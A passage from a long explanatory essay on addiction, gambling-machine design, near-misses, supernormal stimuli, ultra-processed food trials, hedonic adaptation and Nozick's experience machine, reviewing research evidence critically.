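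He might instead drink on Friday while still believing that it is a mistake. Aristotle called this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Heyman's example can't describe it because, like Redish's model, it gives each option a single value. Berridge's theory can, and so can Keramati and Gutkin's model, because both separate urge from judgement.

People sometimes act against their own judgement voluntarily. Someone who stays up late while thinking they should go to bed could usually have gone to bed. So relapse doesn't prove that an addicted person had no choice, though frequent relapse against their own judgement is evidence that choosing otherwise was hard. To find out how often addicted people act against their judgement and how often they instead change their minds, researchers would have to ask them, just before they use the drug, whether they think they should.

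### What the word "disease" does

Part of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because each argument is sound under its own definition of disease. Heilig and colleagues use a practical definition, so it matters to them that the diagnosis helps people get treatment. Pickard's stronger definition requires an underlying fault, and the benefits of the diagnosis can't show that a fault exists.

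The studies that Pickard reviews are mixed on whether the disease label helps. Calling addiction a disease makes people blame addicts less, but it can also make them see addicts as more dangerous and unpredictable. In one line of research, people with mild to moderate alcohol problems felt less able to change when experimenters led them to believe in the disease model, and they felt no less shame. Heilig and colleagues worry more about access to treatment, especially for opioid addiction, where medicines are highly effective.

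People also avoid the word "choice" because it seems to invite blame. Lewis rejects a choice model partly for this reason. Pickard replies that recovery as he describes it requires people to make different choices. Patients at her clinic needed to believe that they could change, so staff held them responsible for what they did but tried not to condemn them. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who has struggled with a compulsion to drink, similarly concludes that addiction is not a disease and that addicts are responsible, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘What Is It Like to Be an Addict?’ Review* (2025).

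### Do addicted people endorse what they do?

| View | Does the person endorse their drug use? |
|---|---|
| Original disease model (Leshner, Volkow) | No. They use the drug whatever they want |
| Revised disease model (Heilig and colleagues) | Sometimes. Their preferences are unstable and may reverse |
| Choice (Heyman) | They endorse each use when they choose it, but not the life that results |
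| Rational addiction (Becker and Murphy) | Yes, including the later costs they foresee |
| Learning (Lewis) | They wanted it at first, but the habit may outlast their reasons |
| Goal-directed use (Hogarth) | They endorse it as a way to get relief, though they may hate needing it |
| Many reasons (Pickard) | It varies, and someone who uses drugs as self-harm may even want the damage |

Volkow says she has never met an addicted person who wanted to be addicted. This is compatible with Heyman's view that addiction involves choice, because a person can choose to get high each day without ever choosing to be an addict. A young smoker, for example, may choose each cigarette expecting to quit within a year, and still be smoking at 50. Volkow's observation is harder to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's model, in which the consumer accepts the addiction as part of the plan.

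## Can gambling machines and apps do what drugs do?

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the same chapter of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, as the substance use disorders. It is the only non-drug addiction with a full diagnosis in the manual. The diagnosis requires at least four of nine symptoms, which include failed attempts to cut down, lying about gambling, and chasing losses (gambling again to win back lost money).

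In *Disordered gambling* (2014), the psychologist Luke Clark asks how gambling can be addictive. He reports that in rats, stimulant drugs raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at least fivefold, whereas food raises it by 37% and sex roughly doubles it. If drugs are addictive because they push dopamine far beyond its natural range, a machine that works only through the eyes and ears shouldn't be. Clark suspects that gambling needs an extra ingredient to be addictive, and he looks for it in how people respond to chance.

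### Why unpredictable rewards keep people playing

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon might get food for every fifth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of pecks needed changes each time but might average five. Slot machines use a similar schedule, called random-ratio, in which every play has the same chance of winning, whatever happened before.

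Suppose each play costs $1 and has a one-in-ten chance of paying $9. The average return is 90 cents, so players lose 10 cents a play on average, but this is hard to notice at first. After 100 plays, about 30% of players would be ahead. After 600 plays, which takes an hour at ten a minute, the average loss is $60, but about 19% would still be ahead. After ten hours, fewer than 1% would be ahead.

An animal on a fixed schedule tends to pause after a reward, because the next few responses are never rewarded. On a random schedule, the next response might be rewarded, so the animal has less reason to pause. Random rewards also make it harder to tell when the rewards have stopped. If a machine has paid out every time, a single loss suggests that something has changed. But the machine in the example has a 12% chance of producing 20 losses in a row when it is working normally, so a long losing streak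 doesn't show that anything has changed.

Unpredictable wins also keep producing reward prediction errors, even after the player has learned that a play returns 90 cents on average. Each $9 win then gives an error of +$8.10, and each loss an error of −$0.90. These errors cancel out over many plays, unlike those from a drug in Redish's model. Under the ordinary learning rule, the player should therefore value a play at 90 cents and stop paying $1 for it.

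Redish and his colleagues later added two factors to their model to explain why some people keep gambling. The first is an early big win, which makes gambling seem much more valuable than it is. The second is that people explain losses away instead of learning from them. In one study that Clark cites, 26% of people with gambling disorder said they had won big the first time they gambled, with an average win of $620. These reports rely on memory, and the 26% would be more informative alongside the same figure for people who gamble without problems.

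Uncertainty may also be exciting in itself. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) describes an experiment in which two monkeys saw pictures that signalled different chances of a reward. The monkeys' dopamine neurons stayed active during the wait, most when the chance was 50% and least when the result was certain. Large slot-machine prizes come up far less than half the time, so this response can explain only part of the machines' appeal.

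Rats can also make bad bets. In experiments that Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014) review in *Nonhuman gamblers*, rats choose between a small certain meal and a larger one that often fails to arrive. If the larger meal is five times the size, it is the worse choice when its chance of arriving is below 20%. Some rats still choose it, especially when the same light flashes whether or not the meal arrives. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the flash itself has become rewarding. In *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats*, Tedford, Holtz and colleagues (2014) used brain stimulation as the prize. A dopamine agonist made the rats choose the riskier option more often.

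### Inside a slot machine

A modern slot machine generates about 1,000 random numbers a second. When the player presses the button, the current number determines the result, and the spinning reels only display it. The player can start again within seconds. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a review of 51 studies, gives this rapid, continuous play as one possible reason machine gamblers seem to reach treatment sooner after they start gambling than other gamblers do.

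Many machines let the player bet on several lines of symbols at once. In one example from the review, a player bets 75 credits across 15 lines and gets 30 back. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine responds with the lights and sounds of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. Players who experience more of these tend to overestimate how much they are winning.

Mike Dixon and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada study these losses by measuring how players' bodies and behaviour respond. Wins make players sweat more than losses do, and bigger wins make them sweat more, according to *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*. Players also tend to pause longer after a win before they spin again. *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) used these pauses to test whether sound helps disguise a loss. When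 a simulated machine played a negative sound after disguised losses, people's pauses became more like those after ordinary losses. The amount of money had not changed, so the usual celebratory sound must help make a disguised loss seem like a win.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed machine gamblers in Las Vegas, and many told her they wanted to keep playing to stay in "the machine zone", a state of absorption in which their worries and surroundings faded. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* examines a similar state under the name "dark flow". These players use money to stay in the zone, and a small return helps because it pays for more spins. They are closer to wireheading than a player who wants the jackpot, because they are pursuing a state of mind. Playing this way also resembles using drugs for relief, and Barton and colleagues report that machines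 attract a higher proportion of people with depression than other kinds of gambling do.

### Do near-misses prolong play?

A near-miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Some machines produce more of them than chance would, because their designers weight the reels so that jackpot symbols often stop just above or below the line that pays. In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that near-misses encourage people to play and cost the owner nothing.

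Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested this idea with a two-reel game. Either the player or the computer chose an icon on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same icon. One spin in six won, and two in six stopped one position away from a match. After each spin, 40 volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue.

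When the players had chosen the icon themselves, near-misses pleased them less than other losses but made them more eager to keep playing. The effect came mostly from spins in which the icon stopped just past the winning position. Near-misses did not have this motivating effect when the computer had chosen the icon. Brain scans of a second group of 15 people showed that regions that responded to wins were also more active after near-misses than after other losses.

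Clark and colleagues think the brain treats a near-miss as a sign of growing skill, which would explain why choosing the icon mattered. A near-miss is a good reason for an archer to keep practising, but not for a slot-machine player to keep playing. The ratings also resemble Berridge's "wanting" without "liking". However, volunteers who say they want to continue are describing a conscious desire, which is not quite what Berridge means by "wanting", and the experiment did not measure how long they would have played.

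Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, argue that the studies that did measure persistence are weak. In one much-cited experiment, three groups saw near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, and then all wins and near-misses stopped. The 30% group kept playing for about ten spins on average, and the other groups for six or seven. But individuals varied so much that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. In another experiment, a near-miss came before every win, and players had a 75% chance of winning after a near-miss, so they were right to take it as a good sign.

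Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, including one in which students paid 5 cents a play for a one-in-five chance of winning 40 cents. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without the students being told. Some students then saw near-misses instead of wins, while others saw losses that were obvious from the first symbol. Among the 178 who continued past that point, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they played. Near-misses also had no significant effect on pigeons pecking for food.

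The method may be too insensitive, though. In a further experiment by Pisklak and colleagues, pigeons clearly learned that a signal meant food, yet showing it after the food had stopped did not make them peck for longer. A test that can miss the effect of a real food signal can also miss the effect of near-misses, which weakens both the group's negative result and the earlier studies that used the same kind of test. The best evidence so far is that near-misses make people say they want to keep playing, but nobody has shown convincingly that near-misses actually make them keep playing.

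### Does gambling change the brain as drugs do?

Researchers can study addiction in gamblers without a drug's direct effects on the brain. In one small scanning study that Linnet cites, people with gambling disorder had a stronger brain response than others while they waited for a possible win. In another, they had a weaker response to winning. These results fit Robinson and Berridge's theory, but Clark notes that other scans have found weaker responses in the same reward regions, so the pattern is not settled.

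Some differences between gambling disorder and drug addiction are clearer. People addicted to drugs often have fewer available dopamine receptors in the striatum, but four studies found no such difference in people with gambling disorder. Amphetamine also released more dopamine than usual in 12 men with gambling disorder, whereas it releases less in people addicted to stimulants. Drugs may therefore have caused some of the changes seen in drug users. If so, those changes aren't necessary for addiction.

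### How many gamblers are harmed, and who pays?

About 46% of the world's adults gamble in a given year, according to an estimate in *Associations Between Coping Strategies and Gambling Disorders in University Students*. The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling estimates that 80 million adults have gambling disorder or problematic gambling, as quoted in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2025). That is about 3% of adults who gamble, assuming a world population of roughly 5.7 billion adults. This percentage can't be compared directly with the drug rates in an earlier section, which counted everyone who had ever been dependent.

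In Britain, 2.4% of all adults scored in the problem gambling range in 2025, down from 2.7% the year before (SBC News, *GSGB for 2025 revealed*, 2026). Suomi, Hahn and Biddle (2025) give 0.7% to 1.0% for Australia, where fewer people gamble than 15 years ago but the rate of problem gambling has not fallen. *A meta-regression analysis of 41 Australian problem gambling prevalence estimates* found that the rate was about 1.35 times as high for each additional 1% of household disposable income lost to machines and casinos. This doesn't show that the machines caused the problems, since people with gambling problems also lose more.

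A small group of gamblers does much of the spending. In a study described in the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*, 2.8% of people had problem gambling, and they accounted for 18.8% of spending. Half of all spending came from 4.2% of gamblers, but fewer than a third of these gamblers had problem gambling.

Other estimates are much higher. The World Health Organization attributes about 60% of gambling losses to people who gamble at harmful levels, according to *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*, an article on a campaign website. That group may include many people who would not count as problem gamblers, which could explain much of the gap. The share also depends on the type of gambling. An Ontario report cited in Stop Predatory Gambling's *The Demographic Sources of Ontario Gambling Revenue* attributes 60% of machine revenue to problem gamblers, but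 only 35% of all gambling revenue to people with moderate or severe problems.

### Are games and social media addictive too?

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, includes gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over gaming and keeps playing despite harm. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media addiction.

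Video games share some features with slot machines. Players can't predict when they will find treasure or beat a monster, and a game often runs several reward schedules at once. Unlike slot machine players, video game players get better results with practice, but games usually get harder as players improve, so the rewards stay unpredictable. In online games with many players, the game world also continues while players are away, which gives them a reason to keep checking it.

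A social media feed is also unpredictable, since a user who refreshes it may or may not find something interesting. But the reward is harder to identify. It could be a joke, a message from a friend, approval from strangers or relief from boredom. People reasonably want some of these, and a message from a friend is real social contact. Without knowing which reward keeps someone scrolling, researchers can't work out the reward schedule or tell whether the person is getting what they came for.

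Critics also worry that almost any enthusiasm could count as an addiction. Clark gives the example of golfers, who spend a lot of time and money on their hobby, think about it often and may feel restless after a week without it. They would meet several criteria on a checklist adapted from drug addiction. Clark replies that golf is a clinical concern only if it seriously interferes with someone's work or family life. Goto, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *Addiction spectrum disorder*, share some of the worry but doubt that a sharp line separates enthusiasm from addiction.

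One proposal is not to count behaviour as an addiction if it is a wilful choice or a way of coping. This would prevent some overdiagnosis, but it would also exclude much drug addiction if Hogarth and Pickard are right that people often choose drugs to relieve distress. A better test, for apps as for drugs, is whether a person struggles to regulate their use despite serious harm. Some app users probably do, but the number of hours someone spends on an app doesn't show whether they are among them.

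Dozens of US states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively. In 2024, New York passed a law to restrict personalised feeds for children. The lawsuits and the law target the design of the product, so they don't depend on whether psychiatrists call heavy use an illness.

Gambling rules can be more specific. Since 2021, Britain has banned online slots from using celebratory effects when the return is no bigger than the stake, and has required each spin to last at least 2.5 seconds. The Australian state of Queensland bans deliberately designed near-misses. There is a case for this ban even if near-misses don't prolong play, because weighted reels mislead players about how close they came to winning.

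### When the designer adjusts the schedule

A company that runs an app can show different versions to different users and keep whichever one holds their attention longest or makes the most money. Fruit trees and cocaine don't adapt to their users in this way. The app's designers don't need to understand why a version works, or intend to harm anyone. If people with poor control over their use respond most strongly to a feature, a test that measures only time spent or revenue will favour that feature.

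The company's interests sometimes match the user's. A game can hold people's attention because they enjoy it, and customers who regret their spending may leave. The same records could help a company find people in trouble and slow the game down for them, or offer them self-exclusion, which a later section covers.

But the concentration of spending gives gambling companies a reason not to do this. In the study where the 2.8% of people with problem gambling accounted for 18.8% of spending, they spent about eight times as much per person as everyone else. A design change that made them spend 10% more would raise revenue as much as one that made everyone else spend 2.3% more.

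## Why do exaggerated stimuli attract us, and why does the pleasure fade?

Biologists found that they could attract birds with cardboard and painted wood long before companies adjusted apps to hold people's attention. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen called an artificial stimulus supernormal if it evokes a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for.

### Long bills and giant eggs

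A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill to get fed. In the 1940s Tinbergen showed chicks model heads and counted their pecks. According to Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that a model with a very long, thin bill drew more pecks than one with a normal bill. A thin red rod with white bands also drew more pecks than a lifelike head, though it hardly looks like a gull.

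Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied how gulls recognise their eggs. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about 200 fake eggs that he decorated with different patterns, as well as square eggs and giant ones. He swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls tended to prefer eggs larger than any a gull could lay.

Tinbergen's results were messier than the textbook versions. In his early experiments on the colour of the patch, chicks pecked at other colours more than he expected. He suspected that his method had put red at a disadvantage, so he ran another test that compared red and black equally and used the result to correct the original data. Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, which reproduces a news report, says he explained this correction at first but had stopped mentioning it by the time he wrote his books in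 the early 1950s. Carel ten Cate, a Leiden University biologist who repeated the experiments, says in the report that the changes made the result look more clear-cut. The correction affects the claim that chicks prefer red, but not the finding about long, thin bills.

### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are larger, brown and flightless. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to small bumps on it that reflected light much as a female's dimpled wing covers do.

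Researchers put four beer bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. In all, they saw six males mount bottles, and none left until someone removed it. The bottles had long been dry, so the beetles weren't after beer. According to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), one male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals. Rentz told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

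Gwynne and Rentz did not offer the male beetles a choice between a bottle and a female, so their observations do not show that animals can prefer a fake to the real thing, although people often cite them as proof. The males may have mistaken bottles for females. They may also have stayed so long because a bottle never provides whatever normally ends a mating, rather than because they found it especially attractive. Tinbergen's and Baerends's experiments are better evidence of a supernormal stimulus because they compared responses to exaggerated and normal models.

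### Why the strongest response can lie outside the natural range

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. In 1959 the psychologist Harley Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at a green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a slightly yellower one. When he tested them with a range of colours, they pecked most at a light of about 540 nanometres, which is further from the yellower light than the rewarded one was. Psychologists call this peak shift.

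Kenneth Spence had already proposed an explanation in the 1930s. An animal learns to approach the rewarded stimulus and to hold back from the unrewarded one, and both tendencies spread to similar stimuli. The table gives invented figures for a bird that gets food for pecking at a 5 cm disc and nothing for pecking at a 4 cm disc.

| Disc | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
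| 3 cm | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 cm | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 cm | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 cm | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 cm | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 cm | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The bird responds most to the 6 cm disc, although it has never seen one before. Its learned attraction to the 5 cm disc is stronger, but it responds less to that disc because it looks more like the unrewarded one.

Newly hatched gull chicks have had little time to learn, so Spence's explanation doesn't apply to them directly. In 1975 the psychologist John Staddon suggested that natural selection can have a similar effect. A chick that pecks at short, fat objects wastes effort, so selection favours chicks that respond more to longer, thinner ones. No gull has a bill as long and thin as Tinbergen's model, so preferring one has never harmed chicks. The preference can extend beyond the shapes found in nature, at least until the object becomes too strange for the chick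 to recognise.

### The mismatch argument

The same reasoning is often applied to people. Sweetness was a useful cue to energy when most sweet things were fruit or honey, and certain faces and bodies were useful cues to a fertile mate. Manufacturers can now supply the cue without the benefit, as with saccharin or a pornographic film. They can also supply a former benefit that is now harmful, such as the calories in a soft drink, since most people who buy one already get enough. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch.

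Food is useful for testing the argument because researchers can control what people are offered and weigh the leftovers. The argument is usually applied to ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. Critics have suggested that companies engineer these foods to be supernormally tasty.

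### Do people overeat because the food tastes better?

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two diets offered the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and nearly the same salt.

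People ate about 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. They rated the meals on both diets as about equally pleasant, and their ratings of hunger and fullness did not differ significantly. So they don't seem to have eaten more because they enjoyed the food more.

People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute. The solid food in those meals also had about 85% more calories per gram. The researchers had matched the diets overall only by dissolving fibre in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, and drinks don't fill people up much.

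Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that made them eat slowly and one with textures that let them eat fast. Participants liked the two diets about equally but ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow one, and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. The slow diet also contained less fat, though the researchers' analysis suggests that this did not explain the difference.

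Tinbergen defined a stimulus as supernormal if it evokes a stronger response than the natural one, whether or not it gives more pleasure, so ultra-processed food may still qualify. Its exaggerated feature may be how easily people can swallow a lot of calories rather than how good it tastes. If so, ultra-processed food with a texture that slows eating is less of a worry than the label suggests.

### How well does the effect hold up?

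Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, think the evidence that ultra-processed food causes obesity is weak. They point out that intake on Hall and colleagues' ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and calculate that the difference in intake between the diets would have disappeared within two more weeks. But intake still differed by 459 kcal a day in the second week, which implies a difference of about 557 in the first. If the difference kept shrinking at that rate, it would take more than a month to disappear, and nobody knows whether it would have kept shrinking.

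Their other criticisms are stronger. In a trial by Hamano and colleagues, nine men ate more and gained more weight during a week of ultra-processed food than on a less processed diet, but some of the gain may have been water. Preston and colleagues put 43 men on each type of diet for three weeks and found no significant difference in how much they ate, although the men lost weight on the less processed one.

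*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial with 55 overweight adults in England, who normally got two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered food for two eight-week diets, both following official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. They also reported a larger improvement in controlling their cravings on the minimally processed diet. However, they rated its flavours lower, so they may have eaten less partly because they enjoyed it less. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet, and none while on the ultra-processed one.

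The review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* looks at some of the same trials and concludes that they consistently show a harmful short-term effect. People seem to eat more on some ultra-processed diets for at least a couple of weeks. But this depends on which foods the diet contains, and a trial of a few weeks can't show that such diets cause lifelong obesity.

### Does a milkshake act like a drug?

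If ultra-processed food hijacked the reward system as drugs supposedly do, it should cause a large release of dopamine. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for such a release in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, which *Cell Metabolism* published in 2025. They scanned the brains of 50 young adults, who ranged from lean to severely obese, after an overnight fast and again starting half an hour after each person began drinking a 418 kcal vanilla milkshake. The scans used the kind of radioactive tracer described earlier, which binds less when dopamine rises.

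On average, the milkshake caused no detectable rise in dopamine. Some people's scans suggested a rise and others' suggested a fall, and the response was not related to body fat. Stimulant drugs typically reduce the tracer's binding by 10–20%, so the effect of a milkshake is probably much smaller. Darcey and colleagues suggest that the positive results of smaller studies may have been wrong. One of these studies is a pilot by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*.

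The people whose scans suggested a rise in dopamine liked the milkshake more and wanted more of it. Across the whole group, however, neither liking nor wanting correlated significantly with the dopamine response. Some of the variation between people may also be noise, because two scans of the same person usually differ by about 6%.

The second scan also started too late to catch a brief burst of dopamine at the first taste, and the researchers excluded people with eating disorders. A small response doesn't prove that a food isn't addictive, since nicotine reduces binding by only about 5%. But the result is evidence against the popular claim that junk food floods the brain with dopamine as cocaine does.

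### What the mismatch story still lacks

None of these trials tests the evolutionary part of the argument, because they compare two modern diets, neither of which resembles what people ate 50,000 years ago. The history of obesity also doesn't fit the argument neatly. Rutigliani and colleagues report that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% of the population in 1980 to almost 35% in 2016, while the share of the diet that was highly processed stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. Americans could still have eaten more of these foods by eating more of everything, but an increase in their share can't explain the trend.

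Mismatch stories are also easy to invent after the fact, because almost any bad habit can be linked to something that once helped people survive. Tinbergen tested his idea by specifying which feature of the bill he thought mattered, exaggerating it and counting the pecks. Forde and colleagues came close to doing this with texture. Researchers who say that pornography or social media is supernormal would need to identify the feature responsible, vary it on its own and show that people respond more strongly to the exaggerated version than to the natural one.

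### Do lottery winners get used to it?

Webb (2025) reports in *When comfort food stops comforting* that eating high-calorie food for a long time can make eating less pleasurable, in both people and animals. In a broader effect that psychologists call hedonic adaptation, people's happiness returns towards its earlier level after a lasting change in their lives.

In the most famous study of how pleasure fades, published in 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same area and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the neighbours at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also got less pleasure than their neighbours from everyday activities such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast.

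The accident victims were clearly less happy than the winners, although retellings often say the two groups ended up equally happy. With only 22 winners and 22 neighbours, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of winning. The margin of error on the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations either way. The researchers also did not know how happy anyone had been beforehand, so they could not measure adaptation directly.

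Later studies were larger or followed people for years. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives 5 to 22 years later, and the benefit showed no sign of fading. It was small, roughly 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000. The effect on how happy people felt was even smaller and could have been due to chance.

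Yearly surveys of the same people show that how fully people adapt depends on the event. In German data, people's satisfaction usually rises around the time they marry and then falls back within a few years. Widows and widowers recover slowly, and many people who stay unemployed don't recover at all. Richard Lucas found little recovery after a serious disability, while Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that people regain about 30–50% of the satisfaction they lost. Some of the apparent adaptation may also come from people changing how they use the rating scale. Someone who has been very ill might rate an ordinary day 8 when they would once have rated it 6.

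### Why would pleasure be relative?

In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed an explanation for why happiness fades even when life has really improved. In their model, happiness exists to guide behaviour and works like a measuring instrument with a limited range. People can feel only so happy or unhappy, and they can't detect very small differences. The instrument is therefore most useful when its whole range covers the options a person actually has.

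Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 100 and that nobody can feel a difference of less than 1. If this range has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 berries, each berry adds 0.1, and a patch with 505 berries feels no better than one with 500. If it only has to cover the harvests found in the family's valley, which run from 480 to 520, each berry adds 2.5 and the better patch feels better by 12.5. When the family moves to a richer valley with harvests between 780 and 820, the scale has to move too, and 800 berries then feel no better than 500 did before.

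The model explains why people compare themselves with their neighbours as well as with their own past, since both show what they could achieve. It fits the survey results less well. If the scale simply moves to match a person's circumstances, people should adapt to long unemployment as they do to marriage. Rayo and Becker could reply that continuing unhappiness is useful when a person might still find work, but this would not explain why many people with a permanent disability remain less satisfied.

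### Simulated agents that are never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether a relative reward helps a simple program learn. Their simulated agents moved around a grid in search of food. The researchers scored each agent by how much food it found, but let it learn from a different reward:

*reward for learning = a × food + b × (food − expected food) + c × (food − aspiration)*

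The weights a, b and c determine how much each part counts. The aspiration is a fixed standard that the researchers chose, while the expectation changes as the agent learns. They treated the total as a crude measure of the agent's happiness.

Comparing rewards with an aspiration helps an agent find food. Suppose four squares lie in a row, with food worth 1 on the last. An agent that learns only from food gets 0 on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one and wanders at random. An agent that subtracts an aspiration of 0.95 from each reward gets −0.95 on each empty square. It learns to value the squares it has visited less than those it hasn't, so it keeps moving forward until it finds the food. It then gets 0.05 a step and stays.

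On a grid of 49 squares, agents that learned only by comparison collected about 2,097 units of food on average, against 1,322 for those that learned only from food. The difference was larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps, with the comparison agents collecting 2,669 units and the food-only agents 840. Agents that used both comparison and expectation did best, with 2,846.

The food-only agents did badly because they had learned too high a value for the old location. A food-only agent that got a full unit of reward at every step there would eventually value it at 100, but an agent with an aspiration of 0.95 would value it at only 5. When the food disappeared, the food-only agent kept returning to the empty square for a long time.

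Agents can also be too dissatisfied. When food was harder to reach, some comparison agents learned such low values for their starting area that they began to avoid the food, because reaching it sent them back to the start. Agents with very low aspirations had the opposite problem. With an aspiration of −0.1, an empty square gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent can collect reward by staying there and will probably never find the food. This is close to wireheading, because the agent gets plenty of reward by its own measure while failing at its task.

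These simulations show that a relative reward can be useful, but they don't show that human happiness evolved for this reason. The researchers tuned the weights and aspirations to suit each grid, and the agents used a simple exploration method that performs poorly when food is scarce.

### Does fading pleasure protect people or drive them to take more?

When a pleasure fades, a person can look for something else or for a stronger dose of the same thing. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes a conflict between reinforcement theory, in which repeating a reward should strengthen the behaviour that produces it, and habituation theory, in which repeating any stimulus should weaken the response to it.

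Fading pleasure should protect people if the urge to seek the reward fades too and other rewards stay as good as before. Someone who eats the same cake every day will probably get bored with it and want something else. Drugs can break both conditions. Tolerance weakens the high, but in Robinson and Berridge's theory the "wanting" stays strong or grows. Heavy use may also raise the standard by which a person judges everything else. If that standard rises from 5 to 8, an evening with friends worth 6 changes from a gain of 1 to a loss of 2. Brickman's lottery winners, who enjoyed breakfast less than their neighbours did, may have had a mild form of this problem, although the study was too small to be sure.

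When pleasure fades, people can move to a stronger stimulus only if one is available. A gull can't lay a bigger egg when it tires of its own, but a drug user can raise the dose and a food company can bring out a sweeter cereal. Exaggerated stimuli and fading pleasure can therefore reinforce each other. As people get used to one product, companies have a reason to make the next one stronger.

The pleasure of brain stimulation may not fade in this way, because the current can bypass the brain's comparison between a reward and what it expected. But some of Olds's rats slowed down, and a few of the patients Delgado described were satisfied for a while, so whether the pleasure fades seems to depend on where the electrode is.

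## Would people plug into a machine that guaranteed pleasure?

The pleasure of real brain stimulation may fade, but a philosopher can imagine a device whose pleasure never does. In *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their next two years of experiences. Nobody would have to stay outside to look after others, who could plug in too.

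Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or anything else. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine would confine us to a world made by other people and cut us off from any deeper reality.

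He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If that theory is right, the machine offers the best life available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument against hedonism as an inference to the best explanation. Most people prefer reality even though the machine offers more pleasure, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. This is not a proof, because people can want things that do them no good. Many philosophers nevertheless treated it as decisive, and the philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 who had said or implied that it refuted hedonism.

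### A whole life or just the pleasure?

The patients with electrodes knew they were pressing a button, but Nozick's machine would give its users an entire simulated life and false beliefs about it. Someone who refuses the machine may therefore be objecting to the deception rather than the pleasure.
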